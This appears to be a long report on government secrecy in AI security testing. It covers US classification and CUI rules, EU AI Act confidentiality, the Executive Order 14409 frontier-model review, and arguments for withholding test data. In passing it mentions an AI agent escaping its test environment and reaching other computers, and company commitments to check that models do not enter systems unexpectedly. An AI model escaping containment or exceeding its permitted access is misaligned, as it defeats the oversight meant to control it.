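# Government secrecy about AI security: what is withheld, why, and what it costs smaller developers, researchers and public oversight

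## What governments withhold about AI, and the legal forms it takes

Government secrecy about AI security means that states do not publish some of what they know about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and the defences against them. This secrecy is recent. For decades companies and universities built and tested AI systems, and officials read the same papers as everyone else. In late 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States began to set up public bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers started to give them some models before release. Intelligence agencies have since become involved too. Together these bodies hold information about commercial products that the products' users have never seen.

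Withholding means any decision by a government not to publish information it holds, whatever the legal form. It covers unclassified documents as well as classified ones. A person who leaks a Top Secret document may go to prison, while an official who posts a finished policy paper too early risks a reprimand. Readers outside government can find neither document, but the rules for withholding and releasing them differ, and a good reason for one form of withholding may not justify another.

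### Five kinds of information

Governments sometimes withhold the rule or threshold that decides which AI models get special treatment. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to set the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that this threshold is classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems into tiers of risk are public.

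Test methods are a separate matter because disclosing them can make the results unreliable. A benchmark is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do, and a cyber benchmark might consist of a hundred software flaws for the model to find and exploit. Anyone who knows the flaws can train a model on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of the model's ability.

Risk findings are what the tests showed, for example that an unreleased model broke into a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. Incident details describe unplanned events, such as how an AI agent got out of its test environment and which computers it reached. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in July 2026 make its AI Office a recipient of serious incident reports.

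Defenders respond to all this with protective measures. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure look for software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. A list of unpatched flaws is perhaps the clearest case for withholding information. It is also one of the shortest-lived, because most of the danger passes once users have installed the patch.

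A single document usually contains several of these. An evaluation report names the test, gives the score, compares it with the threshold and describes the safeguards that failed. Unless someone separates the parts, the whole report is placed under the restriction required for its most sensitive paragraph.

### The bodies that hold it

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are covered frontier models. Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) describes a memorandum of 12 June 2026 that formally makes the agency the "National Manager" for the cybersecurity of national security systems, the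 government computers that handle classified information. Its intelligence and cybersecurity work gives the NSA operational reasons for secrecy that an ordinary product regulator would not have.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has published some of its evaluations. Executive Order 14409 gives NIST's director a consulting role in building the classified benchmarks, but does not name the director among the people the NSA must consult when it designates a model.

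Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it depends on developers agreeing to early testing.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand documents from them. Orrick reports that the July 2026 amendments gave the Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and over those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

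This difference in power explains much about the legal forms secrecy takes. A body that relies on developers' goodwill has to promise them confidentiality in a contract. When a regulator has the legal power to demand information, the law usually also requires it to keep that information confidential. An intelligence agency can classify what it holds.

### Classification

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information may see it. The American rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 (Obama White House, *21st Century Government*). The order was still in force on 3 August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, issued a notice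 listing which agencies may keep records secret past the order's deadlines (ISOO, 2026).

Information can be classified at three levels, depending on the damage to national security that its unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause. Confidential requires damage, Secret requires serious damage, and Top Secret requires exceptionally grave damage. At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

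Expected damage is one of four conditions that must all hold. The person who classifies the information must have "original classification authority", which the President, the Vice President, agency heads and the officials they delegate it to hold. The United States government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, two of which fit AI testing well: scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructures. An NSA-written benchmark of software exploits easily meets the ownership and category conditions.

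The order also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to save a person or agency from embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify information, they must leave it unclassified, and if they doubt the level, they must choose the lower one.

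These rules are good, but weaker than they look. The ban on restraining competition applies only to the official's purpose, so it allows a threshold to be kept secret for sound security reasons even if the secrecy favours large companies with cleared staff over small ones without. Under the order's express terms, the rule about doubt creates no right that a court could review. People who already hold the information lawfully may challenge its status inside the system, and the order protects them from retribution for doing so, but that is of little use to a start-up that has never seen the information.

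Classification also spreads from one document to another. An official with original classification authority makes the first decision and often writes it into a classification guide. Anyone with access who later copies or summarises the material must carry the markings over to the new document, and needs no original authority to do so. To limit this spread, the order requires agencies to show which portions of a document are classified and which are not. Where only a small part is classified, they should put it in a separate annex whenever practicable. An agency could therefore publish the main text of an evaluation report and put the classified material in an appendix, but it can choose not to.

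The official who first classifies information sets a date or event for its release, by default ten years later and at most twenty-five. The order says that no information may remain classified indefinitely, but ISOO lists the NSA among a handful of agencies that may keep some kinds of records classified even beyond seventy-five years. These differences matter little for AI, because a benchmark score is mostly of interest for a year or two, and even the ten-year default is several times longer than that.

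### Restricted Data, which is secret from birth

The ownership condition matters to AI companies because most of the important facts about frontier models originate on private computers. One famous American secrecy regime has no such condition. Nuclear weapons information falls under the Atomic Energy Act rather than Executive Order 13526. The Act's category of "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition does not mention who produced the data, and no official has to mark it as secret. On the government's reading, even a physicist who works out a bomb design alone has created secret information, which lawyers call "born secret".

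The government tested this reading against the press in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had drawn on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article's technical core was Restricted Data wherever he had found it. In March a federal district judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication while the case went on, an order that American courts almost never give against a publisher. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped the suit before any appeal court had ruled on Warren's order, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article that autumn.

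The case is a weak precedent because it produced only one preliminary order from one trial judge, and the government abandoned the suit. It does show that a born-secret rule can reach even a private citizen working from library sources. No such statute exists for AI. If a company discovers that its own model can write a working exploit for a hospital's network, no official can classify that discovery by declaring it dangerous. There are narrow exceptions. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if it was privately funded. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't mention human authorship, so a weapon design written by a chatbot seems to qualify as Restricted Data too. Otherwise, Executive Order 13526 covers a private firm's knowledge only if the government owns, commissioned or controls it.

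### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is American government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to handle with restrictions. Typical examples are personal data, law-enforcement files and business information that companies have submitted. President George W. Bush introduced the designation in a May 2008 memorandum. President Obama rescinded that memorandum in November 2010 and set up the present program by Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010). At that time, agencies were still using their own labels, in what the order calls an "inefficient, confusing patchwork", and often hid the policies behind those labels from the public.

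The detailed rule is eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). It lets an agency treat information as CUI only if a specific law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows the control, and it expressly excludes an agency's general authority to make its own decisions as a basis. Similar to the ownership condition, the rule also excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from the government or was created on its behalf. A developer's internal safety tests are therefore not CUI, though if the developer sends a copy to an agency, the agency's copy may well be.

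The label is also weaker than many people assume. Under the 2010 order, marking information as CUI does not by itself affect whether a disclosure law requires its release. The main disclosure law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), gives anyone a right to government records unless an exemption applies. An agency that refuses a request must cite an exemption, and the CUI marking is not one.

In June 2026, the Pentagon sent Congress draft legislation titled *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, which would let the defense secretary exempt certain controlled unclassified information (CUI) from release. The secretary would have to determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm to the department, and provide that determination to anyone who asks. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access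 laws* (2026) called the authority "broad". At the end of July, a coalition of transparency and press-freedom groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), urged Congress to reject it.

The draft would exempt only national defense information whose release would reveal vulnerabilities in defense operations or programs that an enemy could exploit to cause significant disruption or damage. This is narrower than the phrase "exempt CUI from FOIA" suggests, but it could still cover AI findings. The NSA is part of the department, and results from tests of what AI models can do to military networks closely fit that description. If Congress passed the draft, some unclassified AI findings that might now be available under FOIA could become exempt.

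### Confidentiality by statute or contract

Classification and CUI protect the state's own interests, or interests it has adopted, while confidentiality in the narrower legal sense mostly protects the company that supplied the information.

In Europe, the EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work. They must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests, and they must avoid undermining inspections, investigations or audits. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds the integrity of court and administrative proceedings and of classified information.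 The rules are stricter for certain high-risk systems that police, migration or asylum authorities have developed themselves. The technical documentation stays on those authorities' premises, and only market surveillance staff with the appropriate security clearance may see it, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*.

Article 78 imposes a duty of care and contains no general ban on publication. In principle, the AI Office can announce that a model has failed a test, as long as the announcement reveals nothing the article protects. Disputes will arise over what the article protects. A company can argue that a detailed account of its model's weaknesses is confidential business information because competitors could use it. The Office can answer that a danger to the public is not a trade secret. The article's wording supports both arguments to some degree, and it refers to an EU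 directive on trade secrets that makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

The Trade Secrets Act, a general US statute, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authorisation, trade secrets they learn in their official work. For frontier models, though, the tool used in practice is the nondisclosure agreement. Executive Order 14409 provides that developers may give the government access to covered frontier models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The parties decide what counts as appropriate. A nondisclosure agreement binds only those who sign it, and it can stop both the agency from discussing the model and the developer from discussing the test. Either side can release the other from a promise made for its own benefit, whereas a company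 cannot waive classification or the controls on controlled unclassified information (CUI).

### Non-publication

The last form is hardly a legal one. The government doesn't release a document, even though no law or promise prevents it from doing so. The CUI rule calls such information "uncontrolled unclassified information".

In the leading AI example, Executive Order 14409 called for a framework setting out how developers could voluntarily submit covered frontier models for review before release. Agencies finished it at the end of July 2026. According to Constantin, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and the framework is not, but the White House still declined to disclose the framework's contents.

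Leaving a document unpublished is the mildest form of withholding and the one with the fewest rules. Officials do not have to show that release would cause damage, no purposes are forbidden, and there is no expiry date. Classifying a document to avoid embarrassment violates an executive order, but leaving it unpublished for the same reason breaks no rule, at least until someone files a FOIA request and the agency has to find an exemption. This form of withholding is also hard to recognise from outside, because an unclassified document may still contain CUI or a company's secrets. A reader who knows only that a document is "not classified" cannot tell whether a law restricts its release or officials simply prefer not to publish it.

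The forms differ most usefully in who can end the withholding.

| Form | Who imposes it | Who can end it | What a leaker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official with original classification authority | The classifying agency, or the release date it set | Loss of clearance; in serious cases prosecution |
| Controlled unclassified information | An official who applies a listed category | The agency that applied the label | Discipline, plus any penalty in the underlying law |
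| Confidentiality | A legislature, or the parties to an agreement | Often the company that supplied the information, by consent | Damages or dismissal; prosecution under some statutes |
| Non-publication | Whoever controls the document | The same official, on any working day | Discipline at work |

### Who may publish the score?

Suppose the NSA borrows an unreleased model from a company and tests it on a classified NSA benchmark, where it solves 62 of 100 tasks. Because the model is private property and the benchmark is a state secret, the test raises the question of who may publish the score.

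The government can classify the score if it meets the legal conditions. Government staff produced it, which satisfies the ownership condition, and a measure of cyber capability fits the permitted categories. Damage to national security is harder to show, because the score alone reveals none of the hundred tasks. It might help reveal the threshold for designation, though, if that threshold is a single score. If the public learned that a model scoring 62 had escaped designation and another scoring 65 had not, the threshold would have to be 63, 64 or 65. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of individually harmless items when together they reveal something more. A table of scores and designations is therefore a much stronger candidate for classification than a single score, which is a doubtful one.

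If the government wants to publish its own test result, it can declassify it. But the company lent the model under nondisclosure terms, and if those terms cover test results, the agency also needs the company's consent.

Whether a company may disclose its model's score depends on how it learned the score. If officials told its cleared employees in a classified briefing, those employees may not repeat it to uncleared colleagues, including the engineers who built the model. If the score came in an unclassified letter, only the contract can stop the company from publishing it. Executive Order 14409 lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves both possibilities open. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects that participating companies will learn their models' scores while the public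 will not, and adds that developers without clearance may also be excluded. These are reasonable guesses given the order's wording, but they are still guesses about how agencies will apply it.

The answer changes if the EU's AI Office runs the same test, because Article 78 of the AI Act would restrain the Office from disclosing the company's secrets. The company could presumably waive that protection and publish its own result, but if it also published the test questions, the Office could object that the company had spoiled the next inspection.

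The ownership condition matters because it leaves independent researchers free to publish. Suppose a researcher with no clearance and no contract builds her own set of a hundred exploits from public databases of software flaws, tests the model after its release, and the model happens to solve 62. She may publish that result the same afternoon. So may an engineer at the company who has done the same thing without ever seeing the NSA's tasks. Neither took anything from the government, so Executive Order 13526 does not cover what they found. Under a Restricted Data rule for AI, both results would be secret as soon as the tests finished.

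## The American review of frontier models: what is public and what is not

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 brought nearly every form of withholding into one program. The White House posted the full text of the order, but outsiders have a much harder time finding out what the agencies then did. A good part of what they know comes from unnamed officials, a lawsuit, and people who sat in meetings.

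### What the order sets up

One section of the order covers the review of AI models. It gave three departments sixty days, until 1 August 2026, to build a test and a procedure. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA).

The test is a "classified benchmarking process", which also sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before setting the threshold, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cyber policy), the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA's director also seems to have the power to designate particular models, because the order names nobody else to apply the threshold, although its literal wording gives the director only the power to set it.

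The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not be a covered frontier model under the order.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out to its clients the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. It also warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that nobody outside government will get the usual chance to comment on draft criteria.

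The order's only provision for passing test results to anyone outside government is an instruction to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The instruction sets no deadline, names no official to decide what is appropriate, and does not mention the public.

The procedure is a voluntary framework that agencies had to design with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to select trusted partners, which are organisations that get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

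The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports usually describe the period as running before public release, which comes later. If a company planned to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, government access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. The order does not limit how long the trusted partners may have the model before the public does.

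The 30 days of access apply to covered frontier models, but officials can hardly tell whether a model is covered until they have tested it. Either the developer gives officials access twice, or the NSA makes its first judgment from the developer's own scores. The order doesn't specify which, but the framework presumably does.

The order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline the whole process without breaking any rule the section creates. Ropes & Gray doubted that this would stay true in practice, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet. The clause also restricts only its own section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce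 Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### What changed from the May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm that compared the two texts. Trump himself said he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

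BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30; some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also has the agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, instead of consulting the director directly. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the technology industry and thought the document was otherwise practically the same. In particular, the government still set the standard for a covered model and had a say in who got early access.

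At least one more draft exists, seven pages long and dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. It appears in a list of records that the government refused to release in October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the list describes this draft as including a discussion of "authorities" between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Officials were apparently still working out the order's legal basis about a week before Trump signed it.

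### The June suspension

On 12 June the Commerce Department cut off two commercial AI models. The most detailed account is the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September, when it sued four agencies for records about the review. It contains one side's allegations, which no court has tested, but it gives specific dates and press reports support its outline.

Protect Democracy alleges that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sent a directive to the AI company Anthropic. Within ninety minutes, users worldwide had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The bureau relied on an export-control power that, according to the complaint, no one had ever used to control access to an AI model. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*,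 Forlini (2026) also writes that the government "effectively" took the two models off the market through export controls, and that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

Export controls normally govern what leaves the country or passes to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. One likely explanation is that a company with ninety minutes to comply, and no quick way to tell which of its users are foreign nationals, may have little choice but to switch the models off for everyone.

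Access came back in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a limited set of organisations that government agencies had named as "trusted partners". Protect Democracy alleges that neither the organisations' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. On 30 June, eighteen days after the directive, the bureau lifted all export controls on both models.

All of this happened before the framework existed. Agencies used the order's term "trusted partners" a month before they finished the document meant to explain how to choose such partners. They also used it slightly differently, since trusted partners in the order receive a model before its release, while in June they were the first customers to regain access to a model that Anthropic had already been offering to the public.

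Other companies dealt with the government during the same weeks. Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit distribution of its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but do not know first-hand, so this claim deserves less weight than the dated ones about Anthropic. Forlini reports only that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. By the end of July, the government had dealt with at least three developers, apparently case by case.

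### GOLD EAGLE

The order gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House announced on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. In the press release, quoted in Protect Democracy's complaint, the White House described it as a new model for cyber defence that "has already begun to intake and prioritize identified cybersecurity vulnerabilities".

That press release contains most of what is public. Protect Democracy alleges that the White House named no participating company, published no terms of participation and identified no legal authority for the program. GOLD EAGLE has an obvious reason to keep its list of unpatched flaws secret. Withholding the names of its members and the conditions for joining is harder to justify, because a stated aim of the order is to bring better cyber defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An administrator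 at such a hospital cannot tell from the press release whether the hospital's software supplier takes part.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some kinds of liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and when GOLD EAGLE began they were due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. A senior official acknowledged at the program's launch that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy points out that the Act shields companies that share information but does not itself authorise any agency to run a clearinghouse. The group also alleges that Congress, which had to decide whether to extend the protections, had not seen the program's terms.

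### A finished document that stays unpublished

In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the framework was close to final, but could not say how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, or whether the process would be truly voluntary. The finished text is dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an unnamed official confirmed on Monday 3 August that it was complete.

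The official would not describe the contents, and told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that Protect Democracy quotes in its complaint. This was the closest anyone in the administration came to a public explanation that week. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports the decision never to publish, citing three people familiar with the discussions. The White House declined to comment.

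Some companies learned what the framework contained. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft before the deadline. On 4 August the White House went over the text with industry staff. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. The smaller companies' attendance weakens the claim that only giants saw the rules, but companies without an invitation remained "in the dark", as Axios put it.

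Forlini and Axios differ on whether the document was finished. Forlini wrote that the companies reviewed a "current draft" and that its status was unclear, while Axios called it recently completed. The date on the document supports Axios's account, but a text completed in August could still be revised in October.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism, or something else. Of these, only national security would be a good reason to keep an unclassified document from the public.

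### What reporters learned about the text

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the contents, citing unnamed people who were briefed on the August meetings. No official has confirmed their account.

The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model here is one whose developer does not release the trained parameters. The sources said the text does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

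During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment. Only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. This makes sense because late changes to a model's training or safeguards can make an earlier test result misleading. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably never take part.

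If this is accurate, the order and the framework define a covered frontier model differently. The order sets a threshold of cyber capability and makes no distinction between open and closed models. The framework, as described to Axios, also requires the model to be closed, so an open-weight model could score above the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the review. That would be strange for a security program, because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can already download. A practical defence of the exclusion is that the framework works by delaying release and choosing who gets access first, which is of little use when anyone can run the model from the day it comes out. But testing an open-weight model before release would still be useful, and the reported exclusion gives that up too.

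The document is only seven pages long, which is very little room for the confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms that the order calls for, together with a procedure for choosing trusted partners. The detailed terms are probably in separate agreements with each company. If so, publishing the framework would reveal less than its critics hope, and would also be less risky than its secrecy suggests.

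### Is the framework classified?

The answer seemed to be no in August, but it has been less clear since October. On 30 October the government responded to Protect Democracy's lawsuit with a letter and an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, reports that the index lists the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and that the government claims three FOIA exemptions for it. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers, among other things, internal deliberations.

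The government lawyers' claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's remark on 3 August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or perhaps only some paragraphs of the document are classified. An agency can also classify a document after someone has requested it, but Executive Order 13526 then requires senior officials to direct or take part in the decision for each document. If the text was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who read it at the White House needed security clearances, unless they saw a different version. Nothing public settles the matter, but the lawyers' position deserves more weight because a court can test it.

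The table sets out what is known about each part of the review.

| Component | Status | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Classified | Official text: the order requires a classified process |
| Threshold | Classified | Press report: Constantin. The order applies the word "classified" to the process, and only by implication to the threshold |
| Framework text | Unpublished; whether it is classified is in dispute | Unnamed official in August: unclassified. Government index in October, as reported by Bot Mutiny: exempt in part as classified |
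| Participants | No official list; a few companies known | Press reports on the August meeting, and companies' own statements |
| Trusted partners | Unpublished, both the names and the criteria | Court allegation: Protect Democracy. Press report: Axios found it unclear who would qualify |
| Legal basis | The order is public; no specific statute named for the review | Official text, and court allegation: Protect Democracy |
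| Results | Unpublished, with no duty to publish | Press report: CBS News |

The order cites no particular statute as the legal basis for the review. It opens with the usual formula about the authority that "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" give the President. A president hardly needs a statute to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily. The lack of one matters more if the cooperation is less voluntary than it looks, which would also raise the separate question of whether unpublished terms can amount to law.

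According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's outcome, or even disclose that a review took place. Customers of a new model therefore cannot tell whether the NSA tested it or what it found. In the best-known exception, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". The public did not learn from this what officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

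### From September to December 2026

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text released, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also asked the White House in a letter to release the text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and CBS News found no indication of when that might change. The White House did not answer the network's repeated requests for comment.

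In October the President added a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for artificial intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead it, and that Trump had promised it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, among its other members. As director of national intelligence, Clayton coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so his appointment keeps the policy close to the people who hold the classified benchmark.

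The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Earlier councils usually published their reports, so this report could give the public its first official account of the risks behind the review. It could also cover more than the NSA's benchmark, which leaves out biology.

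The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, in partnership with Clayton. This is law enforcement work and has little bearing on what the government publishes about its tests.

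In the latest development, members of the administration's AI task force met on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed an accord with the administration on AI safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

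These commitments are more public than anything in the framework, since outsiders know who made them and when they fall due. But they concern the companies' own controls and auditors, and do not oblige the NSA to reveal its threshold or the White House to name the trusted partners. It is also unclear from the White House's account of the meeting whether anyone outside the companies will read the auditors' findings. As far as press coverage shows, nobody had published or leaked the framework by early December 2026, and none of the autumn's announcements amended Executive Order 14409 or set a date for releasing the text.

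## The argument for withholding, premise by premise

Officials have said little in public about why they keep AI security information back. Anyone who wants to judge the case for doing so has to assemble it from older arguments about software flaws, ciphers and weapons. At its strongest, the case rests on four premises:

1. The information helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
2. Attackers could not soon get it some other way.
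3. The government can privately tell the people who need it.
4. Secrecy does not hide errors that cost more than it saves.

The argument needs all four premises. Hiding something dangerous achieves little if attackers will have it next month, and keeping it secret does no good if the hospital that needed it never hears about it. Even if all four premises hold, they settle only the security question. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes the same reservation about its framework for AI research, noting that openness also brings economic growth and civilian control of science, which may outweigh a loss of security.

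### Who gains more from publication

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tries to explain how both slogans could be right by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. A published map of a minefield shows the enemy where to walk, and the army learns nothing useful from its readers. With open-source software, disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers can find flaws by probing the program anyway and publication attracts programmers who repair them. Where a disclosure would help both sides a lot, Swire favours sharing the information within a limited group.

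The value of secrecy depends largely on how often attacks are repeated. Swire's model considers how well a hidden defence stops the first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one and tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks these factors as high or low and gives no numbers. A pit covered with leaves may catch one intruder, but a program that runs on millions of computers faces constant attacks from people who share what they learn, so its weaknesses do not stay hidden for long.

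Swire announced the article on a security mailing list, in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to its claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. People notice when someone steals their chair, he replied, but they may not notice when someone hacks them. The criticism is fair, but it counts against secrecy more than against the model, because a government that cannot tell when it has lost a secret will keep relying on that secret.

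AI adds its own reasons for withholding. The clearest is that published test tasks lose their value, even if they end up in a model's training data only by accident. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, when they had seven AI models look for flaws in twelve core components of Windows. They dated Microsoft's later fixes to see which flaws a model might have remembered, and concluded that memory could explain at most 27 of the 248 findings. Swire's factors also favour keeping test items secret, because developers rarely submit models for government testing and a single score reveals little about the tasks.

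But this justifies hiding much less than a whole test. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Armies lose manuals and machines, but they can change a key quickly. His principle is to keep the secret small and easy to replace, although people sometimes quote it as a case against secrecy. Governments have still kept whole cipher designs secret. In an AI test, the tasks correspond to the key, and the rules for running and scoring them correspond to the design.

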